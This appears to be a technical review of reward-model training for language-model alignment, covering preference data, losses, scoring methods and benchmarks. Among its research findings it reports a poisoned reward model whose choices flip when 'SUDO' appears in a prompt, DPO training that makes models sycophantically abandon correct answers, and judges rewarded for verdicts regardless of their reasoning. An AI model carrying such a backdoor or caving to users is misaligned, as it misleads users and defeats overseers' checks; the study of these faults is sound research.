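Most preference datasets are far more fragmented than two triangles. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out that each response usually appears in a single comparison, so N responses come with only N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for every response would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons. The reward model must therefore use the responses' features to relate one comparison to another, and Sun and colleagues argue that in that case the mathematics doesn't require both responses in a pair to answer the same prompt. A judge could compare a goldfish poem with an explanation of a tax rule and pick whichever better serves the user who asked for it.

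They tried this on prompts from two Anthropic datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness, using responses from three open models, each before and after fine-tuning. They trained each reward model on 40,000 labelled pairs, then used it to choose the best of 500 responses to new prompts. Reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs chose better responses than those trained on same-prompt pairs.

To find the reason, Sun and colleagues scored ten responses to each prompt and built two artificial datasets, one pairing the two middle-ranked responses and the other pairing the best with the worst. Same-prompt comparisons of the middle-ranked responses often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt comparisons helped a great deal. Cross-prompt comparisons made much less difference in the best-and-worst dataset. Two randomly drawn responses to one prompt were about as close in score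 as the middle-ranked ones, which suggests that the usual way of collecting pairs produces many with very small margins.

The judge in these experiments was an existing reward model with simulated errors, not a person. It scores every response on one numerical scale, so comparing a poem with a tax explanation is no harder for it than comparing two poems. A person might just pick the response to the more interesting question. If the judging model was trained on same-prompt pairs, its training also did not constrain how its scores for one prompt compare with its scores for another. The results support looking for pairs with wider gaps, but they don't show whether human judges can provide them by comparing across prompts.

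### Which models write the responses

The simplest way to get a pair of responses is to sample the policy twice. These responses are on-policy, while responses from any other model are off-policy. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares the two. Its on-policy pairs came from Qwen3-8B-Base, the policy being trained, and its off-policy pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. GPT-4.1 picked the better response in each pair. A reward model was trained on these choices, and the policy was then trained on the reward model's scores.

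| Pairs used for the reward model | Policy's win rate, judged by GPT-4.1 | Score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Off-policy | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Training on better-written responses made the reward model worse, presumably because it then had to score text unlike any it had seen. Adding these responses to the on-policy pairs raised the win rate but not the medical score. *Chasing the Tail* suggests the added pairs taught superficial features that appeal to the GPT-4.1 judge. But on-policy pairs go out of date as the policy changes.

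If the two responses in each pair come from different models, the reward model also learns every difference between those models, including those that nobody judged. This follows from the density-ratio result. Suppose a strong model ends 30% of its answers with an offer of further help, and a weak model does so in 3%. If the developer always marks the strong model's answer as chosen, an answer with the offer beats one without it in 29.1% of pairs and loses to one in 2.1%. The odds are 14 to 1, which adds 2.6 points to the score of any answer that ends with an offer. If a judge instead picks the strong model's answer 70% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the offer, the bonus falls to 0.7 points. It disappears only when each model wins half the time. Models can differ in length in the same way, and some developers balance length across the two sides.

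One way to break the connection is to have a stronger model write the bad response and a weaker one write the good response, as *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes. To get a high-quality bad response, its developers had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the prompt so that it went slightly off topic, then gave the stronger model the rewritten version. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) uses a similar method, but a single model writes both responses so that neither has its own house style. For code, *RightDiff* (2026) draws on a dataset whose makers inserted bugs into working programs and removed giveaways such as comments about the error.

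These methods control the difference between the responses by narrowing it, which also narrows what the reward model learns. Pairs built from off-topic answers teach it relevance, and pairs built from planted bugs teach it to notice the kinds of bug that were planted. Simple corruptions can still work better on a narrow task. *PORT* (2024), which applies DPO to steps of mathematical reasoning, reports better results on word problems when the rejected steps are correct steps with corrupted digits than when they come from a weak model. A weak model sometimes writes a valid step, which the pair then wrongly labels as the worse one.

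### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

A model can pick up habits from preference pairs even when those habits aren't visible in the pairs. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released its training data and intermediate versions. They asked each model 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then objected with one of 11 challenges, such as "Are you sure?" They counted a switch to a wrong answer as sycophantic agreement. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 did this 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

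About half of the DPO data came from delta learning, which needs no judge. Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response, and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model is also 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%. Reversing the labels, so that the smaller model's responses were the chosen ones, lowered the rate to 0.6%. Blank and colleagues then trained 15 students on different pairs of teacher models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates, much as expected from the density-ratio result.

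The pairs do not appear to favour agreement with the user. Only 4% contain more than one exchange, and a user corrects a fact in only 11 of roughly 260,000. The chosen responses agree with the user no more often than the rejected ones do (5.9% against 6.4%). When exactly one of the two responses endorses a user's false claim, it is the chosen response only 10.6% of the time.

Blank and colleagues also tried to find the examples responsible for the sycophancy, using a method that compares the change each pair would make inside the network with the change that accompanies sycophancy. The method's inventors had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63% by dropping 30,000 examples, but here dropping up to 60,000 had only weak effects. The method may have missed the worst examples. However, about 75,000 randomly chosen delta-learning pairs were enough to produce the full effect, which also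 suggests that many pairs across the dataset each contribute a little. A developer could therefore discard most of the data at random and still get a sycophantic model.

Blank and colleagues measured these effects in DPO-type training and didn't test a separate reward model. Six other contrastive objectives raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO, while ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone produced less than half the increase. A reward model trained on the same pairs would probably give high scores to text that resembles the larger model's. It would reward caving in to the user only if it associates that behaviour with the larger model's ordinary answers. A DPO student might make the association more readily, because training pushes it to write like the larger model, whereas a reward model only has to recognise the writing. Researchers could settle whether a reward model learns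 to reward caving in by training one on the original labels and another on reversed labels, then comparing how they score firm and yielding replies. This would take fairly little compute.

Blank and colleagues recommend choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, or having a judge pick winners from a large pool of models. The judge-selected half of OLMo 3's data produced less than half of the full dataset's effect. Some transfer may be hard to avoid, since more capable models tend to be more sycophantic and to write better answers. The evidence so far covers two families of training data, students with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and one test of sycophancy.

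### How far apart the two responses should be

Pairs with an obvious winner get reliable labels but teach crude distinctions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that if every rejected response is plainly bad, the data may teach a reward model about format or refusals but nothing about subtle truthfulness. Close pairs can teach finer distinctions, but their labels are much noisier. When the true rewards of two responses differ by 2, a majority of three independent judges picks the better one 96% of the time. When they differ by 0.2, it takes about 270 judges to reach 95%.

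Theoretical results seem to conflict on how close the two responses should be. Pukdee and colleagues favour large margins, which make the ranking easy to get right. Sun and colleagues conclude that the responses should be fairly close, because their bound on the error in a learned margin contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the first response wins. The factor is 4 when both responses are equally likely to win and 101 when p is 0.99. When one response is almost certain to win, the developer can learn from the comparison that the margin is large, but hardly anything about how large.

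A simple case reconciles them. Suppose one feature determines quality, and the developer wants to learn its weight from pairs that differ by more or less of it. The information in one verdict is then proportional to

$$m^2\,\sigma(m)\,\big(1 - \sigma(m)\big)$$

This is zero for an exact tie and falls towards zero again for very wide margins. It peaks at a margin of about 2.4, where judges pick the better response 92% of the time. So for a feature that can vary a lot, the best pairs are those where judges usually, but not always, pick the better response. Some features can't produce margins that wide; a small factual slip in a long answer, for example, may never produce one above 0.3. The only way to teach the reward model that such slips matter is to collect many close pairs that contain one, or to get much better labels.

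Some developers combine clear and close comparisons. *ToolRM* (2025), on reward models for software agents that call tools, describes balancing the data across the range from weak to strong preferences. *RightDiff*'s reward model, which writes out a judgement instead of returning only a score, trains first on 50,000 general pairs, then on 5,000 borderline ones that the partly trained model judges correctly in two to six of eight attempts. This success rate is a practical substitute for the margin between the two responses, which nobody can observe, though a pair that the model keeps getting wrong may have the wrong label.

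### Who picks the winner

Random mistakes by judges weaken the learned preference but usually don't reverse it. Suppose the better response should win 88% of the time, a reward margin of about 2, but one label in five is reversed at random. The observed win rate drops to 73% and the learned margin to about 1. The better response still ranks higher, and the model can learn that ranking with enough data. Mistakes with a common cause, such as a taste for confident answers, are worse because the same bias recurs in any additional data.

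Sun and colleagues raised the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%, with most mistakes on close pairs, and the reward models got steadily worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends using three annotators per pair and discarding any pair on which fewer than 70% agree, which keeps only unanimous verdicts. The rule removes many bad labels, but a quarter of perfectly even pairs still pass it, each with an arbitrary winner. It also inflates the margins the reward model learns. If each annotator picks the better response with odds of e^m to 1, three who agree pick it with odds of e^{3m} to 1, so the learned margins are three times too large. Training a policy on these rewards with an unchanged KL penalty in effect cuts that penalty to a third.

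According to the handbook, a language model costs about a tenth as much as a person and agrees with people 85% to 90% of the time. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested how much each kind of judge improves a reward model. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering with human annotators raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already labelled added 0.9 points.

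How the annotators worked mattered as much as their being human. In another test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised a reward model's score from 71.0 to 71.4. This is hardly evidence of a gain, since the separate batches of data could differ by up to 0.6 points before anyone relabelled them. The score reached 72.1 when annotators also had notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain, and 74.2 when they also had to look up facts in a search engine and have code run. Developers should pay annotators to spend time checking responses, since quick judgements may add little.

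### How many pairs to buy

Liu and colleagues collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and used them to compare the effects of volume and curation. On an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial reward model, whereas adding more curated pairs kept improving it. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of that early version, outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Language models labelled much of the public data, so the uncurated pairs may have repeated the same systematic mistakes millions of times.

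Liu and colleagues looked for pairs that the current reward model would get wrong. They tested the model on human-labelled pairs and fetched similar pairs from the unlabelled pool, eight for each pair the model got wrong but only one for a pair it got right with 90% confidence. Language models then labelled the fetched pairs, using human examples as a guide. In the later, automatic stage, the researchers accepted without further checks any pair whose label matched the reward model's prediction. This takes little work, but it can't catch a wrong label that the reward model also predicts.

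Pairs with reliably wrong labels are as informative as correctly labelled ones, provided the developer knows which labels to reverse. Liu and colleagues took pairs whose labels had failed their checks, swapped chosen and rejected, and added them to the 26 million curated pairs. The 8-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that gives every pair a weight instead of keeping or discarding it. The weights are learned from a small, trusted set of examples. The researchers train the reward model for a while, calculate for each pair how the loss on the trusted set would change if that pair counted slightly more, adjust the weights, and continue training. A formula based on each pair's content can then assign weights to new pairs. Weights learned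 with a small reward model also work for much larger ones.

Weighting 155,577 pairs from Arena's users, using a trusted set of maths, science and coding questions, reduced the loss on new questions of that kind to 0.578. The best method of selecting a subset reached 0.619. Unweighted training reached about 0.68, barely below the 0.693 of a model that gives every response the same score. The unweighted model was very small, with half a billion parameters, but the result shows that a large general dataset may teach a model little about a particular field. Weighting also made a mixture of human and synthetic labels more useful than either source alone. The method depends on the trusted set, which had 6,796 examples in this test, and any bias in it will affect all the weights.

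Adding more pairs from the same sources also strengthens whatever else the model learns from them. When Blank and colleagues increased the number of delta-learning pairs, the student became more sycophantic at nearly the same rate as it got better at preferring the chosen responses.

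## Choosing the model and the training objective

### The standard build

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the usual way to turn a language model into a reward model. At each token (a word or part of a word) of the prompt and response, the network produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers representing the text so far. The developer adds a linear head, a set of weights that turns one hidden state into a single number. The head computes the score from the last token's state, because only that state can reflect the whole response. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the head has 4,096 weights. Training with the pairwise loss adjusts them along with the billions of pretrained weights.

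Developers usually go through the preference pairs only once, to avoid overfitting. The model can still overfit if the pairs come from rankings of several responses, as happened with InstructGPT. If a labeller ranks nine responses, each one appears in eight pairs, so a single pass over shuffled pairs trains the network on it eight times. When all the pairs from a prompt are in the same batch, each response affects only one update. Averaging the loss over each prompt's pairs also stops a ranking of nine responses, which yields 36 pairs, from counting six times as much as a ranking of four, which yields six.

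Some developers have trained reward models on more than which of two responses won. For Llama 2, Meta changed the loss to −log σ(m − g), where m is the margin and g is larger when the judge reported a stronger preference, so a clear winner had to lead by more to reach the same loss. Meta dropped g for Llama 3 because the gains shrank as it scaled up. The Starling models learned from whole rankings through the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the responses, then the best of the rest, and so on. If three responses score 1, 0 and −1, the first has a 67% chance of coming top and the second then has a 73% chance of beating the third, so the full ranking has a probability of 49%. With only two responses, Plackett-Luce is the same as the Bradley-Terry model. According to Lambert, no change to the standard loss has become settled practice.

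### What the pretrained network brings

Reward training starts from a pretrained network because a few hundred thousand comparisons are too few to teach a network English. The network already represents meaning, tone and style, and the comparisons mostly teach it which of these to reward. The reward model can therefore score sentences that appear in no preference pair. But pretraining also gives the network biases that the comparisons may not remove.

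Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such leanings in ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They used questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Earlier work with this method had compared two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom".

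To measure the difference, Christian and colleagues used two word lists from psychology, one for agency (individual goals and success) and one for communion (relationships with other people). Across 27 positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on 27 negative questions, such as the one about the worst thing ever. Among their ten top-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

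The same split appears in the underlying language models before any reward training. Christian and colleagues compared two language models using the formula behind DPO's implicit reward, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they give to an answer. This value can be enormous for junk tokens that neither model would write, so they multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities. By this measure, in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, Llama favoured "Freedom" over "Love" more than Gemma did, and the gap generally widened with model size. When they trained reward models on both families with identical data and settings, the difference appeared again and persisted across sources and amounts of preference data.

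Preference data rarely includes one-word answers to questions about the greatest thing ever, so the comparisons teach the model very little about the responses in this test. The test shows that the choice of base model can determine a score when the pairs leave it undetermined, and a developer who picks a base model for its benchmark results may not notice this effect. It doesn't show that a Llama-based reward model would misjudge a more typical response, such as a tax explanation.

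### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Many accounts of reward modelling credit the comparison itself for how well the models generalise. There are two separate claims here. One is about data: a judge who compares two responses doesn't need a consistent scale. The other is about the loss, and it can be tested with the data held fixed, because a developer who has collected pairs can still train on each response separately. A pairwise loss depends only on the margin between the chosen score r_c and the rejected score r_r. A typical pointwise loss is

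$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{point}} = -\log \sigma(r_c) - \log \sigma(-r_r)$$

which pushes every chosen response above zero and every rejected response below it.

The argument for the pairwise loss is that anything that shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt equally cancels out. Suppose a prompt is so easy that both responses look good, and the model scores the chosen one 3 and the rejected one 2. The margin is 1, so the pairwise loss pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with equal strength, 0.27. The pointwise loss pushes the chosen score up with a strength of only 0.05 and the rejected score down with a strength of 0.88. Much of this update lowers the prompt's average score, which has no effect on which response ranks higher.

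Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested whether this matters by comparing eight methods that, like DPO, train a policy directly on preference pairs. Four use pairwise losses and four use pointwise ones. The published versions differ in many other ways, so the researchers gave every method the same preliminary fine-tuning, added a strength setting, β, to two that lacked it, and tuned each method over at least six values of β and, in most cases, several learning rates. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts with a language model as judge.

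| Pairwise method | Win rate | Pointwise method | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | APO-Zero | 17.3% |
| ORPO | 20.9% | Cal-DPO | 15.2% |
| IPO | 19.1% | NCA | 15.1% |
| DPO | 19.0% | ASFT | 13.5% |

At this size, dividing the eight methods into four pairwise and four pointwise gave the largest gap on every measure, out of the 70 ways to split them into two groups of four. Every pairwise method also beat every pointwise one on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, but the gap was unclear on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model given the same task. When the Llama model had the easier task of summarising Reddit posts, most methods won more than 90% of comparisons and a pointwise method did best.

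Tuning mattered about as much as the loss. Adding β to ASFT raised its win rate by 43 points on the Reddit summaries and by 8 points in a test of the 8-billion-parameter model. A developer who reads that a new objective beats DPO should first check whether both were tuned the same way.

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the pattern to network capacity. A pointwise loss makes the network use some of its capacity to remove differences between prompts. A large network on an easy task has enough capacity for this, and a small network on a hard task has too little under either loss, so the choice of loss matters only in between. They tested this with tiny networks that received two numbers, one for the prompt and one for a response's quality. On half the prompts, they added 0.9 to the quality of both responses. With three hidden units, the pairwise losses ranked the responses more accurately.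 With one unit the results overlapped, and with more than four the difference disappeared. Without the added 0.9, all the losses did equally well at every size.

The toy problem favours pairwise training by design. A network could rank every pair correctly by outputting the quality number unchanged, while the pointwise loss also requires it to learn which prompts have the extra 0.9. So the experiment shows that prompt offsets can cause a gap like the one in the table, but not that they caused that one. The evidence from real models is weaker. Scores varied more from prompt to prompt after pairwise training with the 8-billion-parameter model, but results with the smaller model were mixed.

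### When only the order matters

Sun and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that a reward model needs only order consistency, meaning that it ranks responses as the true reward would. Best-of-n, for example, picks the same response whether the scores are 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 10. If only order matters, the Bradley-Terry loss is one option among many. They propose breaking up the pairs, labelling each chosen response 1 and each rejected response 0, training any ordinary classifier on the single responses, and using its log-odds as the score.

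This works because a good response tends to win regardless of its opponent. A Bradley-Terry model estimates the probability that one response beats a particular opponent, while the classifier estimates the probability that a response beats whichever opponent it was paired with. If the opponents for a prompt all come from the same pool, that probability rises with quality, so the classifier still ranks the responses to that prompt by quality.

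They also prove a guarantee that covers both approaches, but it requires very clean data. For example, if a model agrees with 99.75% of the labels, and the annotators are at least 97.3% reliable on 95% of the pairs, the model is certain to order at least 70% of pairs correctly. Labels like InstructGPT's are far too noisy for the guarantee to be useful, so the case for classifiers depends on experiments.

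Sun and colleagues trained more than 12,000 reward models and tested them using best-of-500, as in their work on cross-prompt pairs. The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models, and they improved more steadily as the number of labelled pairs rose from 5,000 to 40,000. Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but their performance fell more as errors increased. The researchers could also use LightGBM, a standard package that builds decision trees, because the classifiers don't need to process responses in pairs.

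The loss for such a classifier has the same form as that of ASFT, which came last in the table above, but the two studies differ in almost everything else.

| | Gorbatovski and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they trained | Whole language models, scored by their own token probabilities | Small networks and decision trees, reading fixed numerical summaries of each response |
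| Labels | Existing preference datasets | An existing reward model with 5% to 38% simulated errors |
| Test | Quality of the trained policy's answers | Reward of the best of 500 responses |
| Better loss | Pairwise, at 7 to 8 billion parameters | Pointwise, unless labels were very clean |

ASFT's score is the log-odds of the response's probability, averaged per token. Even before training, this score differs greatly between prompts, because a language model assigns a much higher probability to the capital of France than to the next line of a poem. A pointwise loss has to remove these large offsets. A small network that outputs a separate score doesn't start with them, which may be why the same loss did well for Sun and colleagues. Neither study tested the standard design, a full language model with a linear head, under both losses. A developer could do so with fairly little compute by training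 one model with each loss on the same pairs.

Ranking responses correctly is also enough for best-of-n but not for reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward gaps matters too. Suppose the starting model writes three responses equally often and the KL penalty coefficient β is 1. If the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the optimal policy writes the best response 67% of the time, but raising the top reward to 10 increases that to 99.98%. A classifier can therefore get every ranking right and still make the policy collapse onto one answer. Sun and colleagues tested only best-of-n, partly because training thousands of policies would have taken too much compute.

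The classifiers' results weaken the claim that reward models generalise because of the pairwise loss. They aren't evidence against asking judges to compare, since the classifiers' labels still came from comparisons.

### Two ways to read a score from the same network

How the score is computed can matter even when the data, the loss and the starting network are identical. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared DPO's implicit reward with the score from a linear head:

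$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$$

Here h is the hidden state after the whole response, u is the head's list of weights, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The researchers trained both kinds of model on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The explicit models were usually more accurate on new pairs from the same dataset, and also when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses. On mathematics and code, which were new subjects, the implicit models did as well or better.

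Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model can learn to judge answers without learning to write them. This rules out earlier researchers' suggestion that such models generalise worse because raising a correct answer's reward also means making the model more likely to write it. To score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one, the model's total probability of writing a correct answer never needs to rise by more than a factor of exp(δ/β), where β is the multiplier in the implicit reward. With δ at 1 and β at 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. A model that started out writing a correct answer once in a trillion attempts could therefore score every answer pair correctly after training while still writing a correct answer only once in about 45 million attempts.

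An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles confirmed that an implicit reward model can recognise correct answers without being able to produce them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. The implicit reward model failed to produce any valid routes, yet it picked the valid route over an invalid one 99.3% of the time on new examples, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model.

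Their own explanation is that implicit rewards depend on the exact tokens in a response. Suppose a judge prefers a response that contains the word "sofa", and that at this point in the sentence the model gives "sofa" and "couch" a probability of 0.4 each, with the remaining 0.2 spread over many other words. Consider a training step that changes only the network's last layer, which turns hidden states into word probabilities. The step changes the log-probability of each word in proportion to

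$$\langle e_{\text{word}} - p,\ e_{\text{sofa}} - p \rangle$$

where p is the list of word probabilities and e is a list with a 1 for the given word and zeros elsewhere. For "sofa" this comes to about 0.52, and for "couch" about −0.48. The words compete for the same probability, so rewarding one lowers the reward for its synonym. With a linear head, training on the first response changes the second response's score in proportion to the inner product of their hidden states. A pretrained network represents the two sentences almost identically, so both scores rise.

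DPO's scores are therefore less reliable when a good answer is phrased in new words. This matters most to developers who want to use a DPO-trained model to judge other responses. These tests measured how accurately the models ranked pairs, so they don't directly show how much this weakness harms the policy that DPO produces.

### Protecting and reshaping the hidden states

Razin and colleagues also prove that in some settings an explicit reward model can correctly score tokens that never appeared in training, while an implicit one fails. The proof requires that responses deserving similar scores have hidden states that lie close together. Pretraining provides some of this structure, but training on the pairwise loss can damage it. Any change that separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones lowers the loss, even if it discards distinctions the training pairs didn't need.

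One safeguard is to keep the original text-generation head next to the new scoring head and train both:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

where the second term is the usual loss for predicting the next token, for example on the chosen responses, and α sets its weight. If the shared hidden states lose information needed to write text, that term rises. The method is an old one. Lambert notes that OpenAI's 2021 model for checking answers to school maths problems trained on both tasks at once, but later work dropped the text loss as a default. The extra term needs little new machinery, though a large α would hold the network back from learning what the judges wanted.

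Another option is to apply a contrastive loss to the hidden states. The developer chooses which responses should have similar states and which should not, then trains with the InfoNCE loss, using the similarity between states as the score. For example, an explanation might be matched with its paraphrase and contrasted with a version containing a false date. This directly trains the network to keep the states similar when only the wording changes and to separate them when the date changes, whereas a preference label only indicates which response is better. But the developer has to know in advance which differences are irrelevant. If translations count as matches, the reward model will be less able to penalise an answer in the wrong language.

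### POLAR: pairs without a judge

A more ambitious approach gives reward models their own pretraining stage. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, POLAR (policy discriminative learning), which trains a network to tell whether two responses came from the same language model. This requires no human labels because the developer knows which model wrote each response.

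The researchers assemble a large pool of language models of different sizes and designs. For each prompt, they draw two responses, A₁ and A₂, from one model and a third, B₁, from another. The network reads the prompt with two responses at a time, a reference and a candidate, and outputs a score for how well the candidate matches the reference. With A₁ as the reference, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pretrain}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, A_1, A_2) - r(x, A_1, B_1)\big)$$

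The training objective is the Bradley-Terry loss with "written by the same model" in place of "preferred". The network starts from a pretrained language model, InternLM2.5, and trains on the new data for one epoch.

At this point the network can recognise similarity but has no notion of quality. To supply one, the researchers draw three responses from a single model and have people rank them as A, B and C, from best to worst. The best response becomes the reference, and the network learns to score the second-best as closer to it than the worst:

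$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{finetune}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, A, B) - r(x, A, C)\big)$$

During reinforcement learning, the developer supplies a good reference answer for each prompt, and the policy earns more reward the better its answer matches.

Dou and colleagues justify this with the formula behind DPO, which relates any reward function to the difference between the ideal policy and the starting policy. A network that has learned to measure differences between policies in general should need few examples to learn the one people want. The formula doesn't show that this transfer will work, since the features that best identify a language model, such as the headings it uses most often, may have little to do with quality.

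On a benchmark of ranked responses, the 7-billion-parameter POLAR model was given the top-ranked response as its reference and had to pick the better of the second and third. It was right on 81.0% of science and technology questions, against 54.8% for the best competing reward model. The competitors' prompts also included the reference when that improved their accuracy, but those models hadn't been trained to use one. As a reward for reinforcement learning, POLAR raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average over 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 56.3, while a competing reward model with 72 billion parameters raised it to 49.6.

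POLAR differs from ordinary reward models in both its pretraining and its use of references. The researchers separated the effects of these two differences by training an InternLM3 policy with different versions of the reward model. The policy averaged 56.5 before this training.

| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without references | 57.6 | 59.7 |
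| With references, no POLAR pretraining | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Full POLAR | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Pretraining added 3.2 points at the smaller size and 2.4 at the larger one, while reference answers added 1.9 and 1.0 respectively. Fine-tuning the policy to imitate the reference answers left its average at 56.4, so the reward model contributed more than the content of those answers. The versions without pretraining were competitive at predicting human preferences and fell behind only when a policy was trained on their scores.

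Dou and colleagues also fitted curves to the pretraining loss of five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters. With N for the number of parameters and C for the computation used in training, the fits were

$$L = 0.9\,N^{-0.0425} \qquad L = 2.4\,C^{-0.0342}$$

and both matched the data closely (R² of about 0.99). The exponents are small: ten times as many parameters cut the loss by 9%, and ten times as much computation cuts it by 8%. The curves also predict success at telling language models apart, not agreement with people, so they can't say how much better a larger POLAR model would be as a reward.

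POLAR requires a reference answer for every training prompt. This is reasonable for a maths problem or a factual question, but works less well for the goldfish poem, since an excellent poem might look nothing like the reference.

### Judges that write before they score

A language model can also judge responses without a linear head. The developer gives it the prompt, the responses and instructions, and it writes a verdict. Lambert reproduces a widely copied set of instructions from 2023, which tell the judge to compare two answers, write a short explanation and then name the winner or declare a tie. They also tell it to ignore the answers' order and length, which are known to sway such judges.

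A simpler kind of generative reward model sees one response, answers whether it is good, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. Razin and colleagues found that this kind shares the main advantages of the linear head over implicit rewards. The algebra suggests why. A language model's log-odds for "Yes" against "No" are

$$\log \frac{\pi(\text{Yes})}{\pi(\text{No})} = \langle u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}},\ h \rangle$$

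where each u is the list of weights that the last layer uses for that word. This is a linear head on the hidden state, with weights that pretraining has already set. The score depends on the probability of a fixed word after the response, so a synonym inside the response doesn't compete with anything.

Letting the judge reason before its verdict gives it more computation to work with. A linear head has to score a long proof after a single reading, while a judge that writes can check the proof line by line, redo a calculation or count the words in an answer with a length limit. The added computation is large. If the judge writes 500 tokens per response, it has to generate 500,000 tokens to score 1,000 responses, while a linear head needs only 1,000 readings. The verdict can also change from one run to the next. Developers often reduce this variation by making the judge pick its most probable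 token at every step, or they can average several runs, which takes more computation with each run.

Lambert reports that generative judges tend to score lower than ordinary reward models on tests built for reward models. This is weak evidence about current judges, because the underlying language models have improved quickly and developers now train some models specifically to judge, including *RightDiff*'s. This training usually rewards a judge when its verdict matches the label, regardless of its explanation. A judge that picks an answer because it is longer and then praises its accuracy gets the same reward as one that checked the facts, as long as the label favours that answer.

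## Testing a reward model beyond its training pairs

A reward model's accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which it scores the better response higher. Accuracy depends heavily on where the pairs come from. The easiest test uses pairs that the developer held out of the training data. Harder tests use new prompts, then responses from different models, then responses reworded without changing their meaning. The last test is to train a policy on the reward model's scores and see whether the policy's answers improve.

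### Held-out pairs

A test on held-out pairs shows whether the reward model has learned something about the judges' preferences or has only memorised examples. The developer should hold out whole prompts, because a response that appears in several pairs could otherwise end up in both the training and test sets. Noisy labels limit how high the model can score. If a reward model picks the better response 90% of the time but a fifth of the test labels are wrong at random, it will agree with only 74% of the labels. Two judges with that error rate would agree 68% of the time, so 74% is a good result.

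Testing a reward model on held-out pairs can't reveal a fault that the training and test pairs share, or one that ordinary pairs never trigger. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) includes an extreme case, a reward model whose makers poisoned 10% of its training examples. It chose correctly on 73.9% of ordinary pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, the best result of the four reward models in the study. Adding the word "SUDO" to the prompt reversed 92.5% of its correct choices.

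### New prompts

Public benchmarks test reward models on prompts outside their training data. *RewardBench* (2024) gives each prompt one chosen and one rejected response, so guessing scores 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unreleased prompts from real chatbot users, and the researchers checked for overlap with 20 widely used evaluations. In five of its six parts, the reward model scores one right response and three wrong ones and gets credit only if it scores the right one highest, so guessing scores 25%.

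| Part | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong responses | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | They reach the wrong answer | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | They comply where a model should at least partly refuse | 96.7 |
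| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different prompt | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong answers to a question with several right ones | 81.2 |

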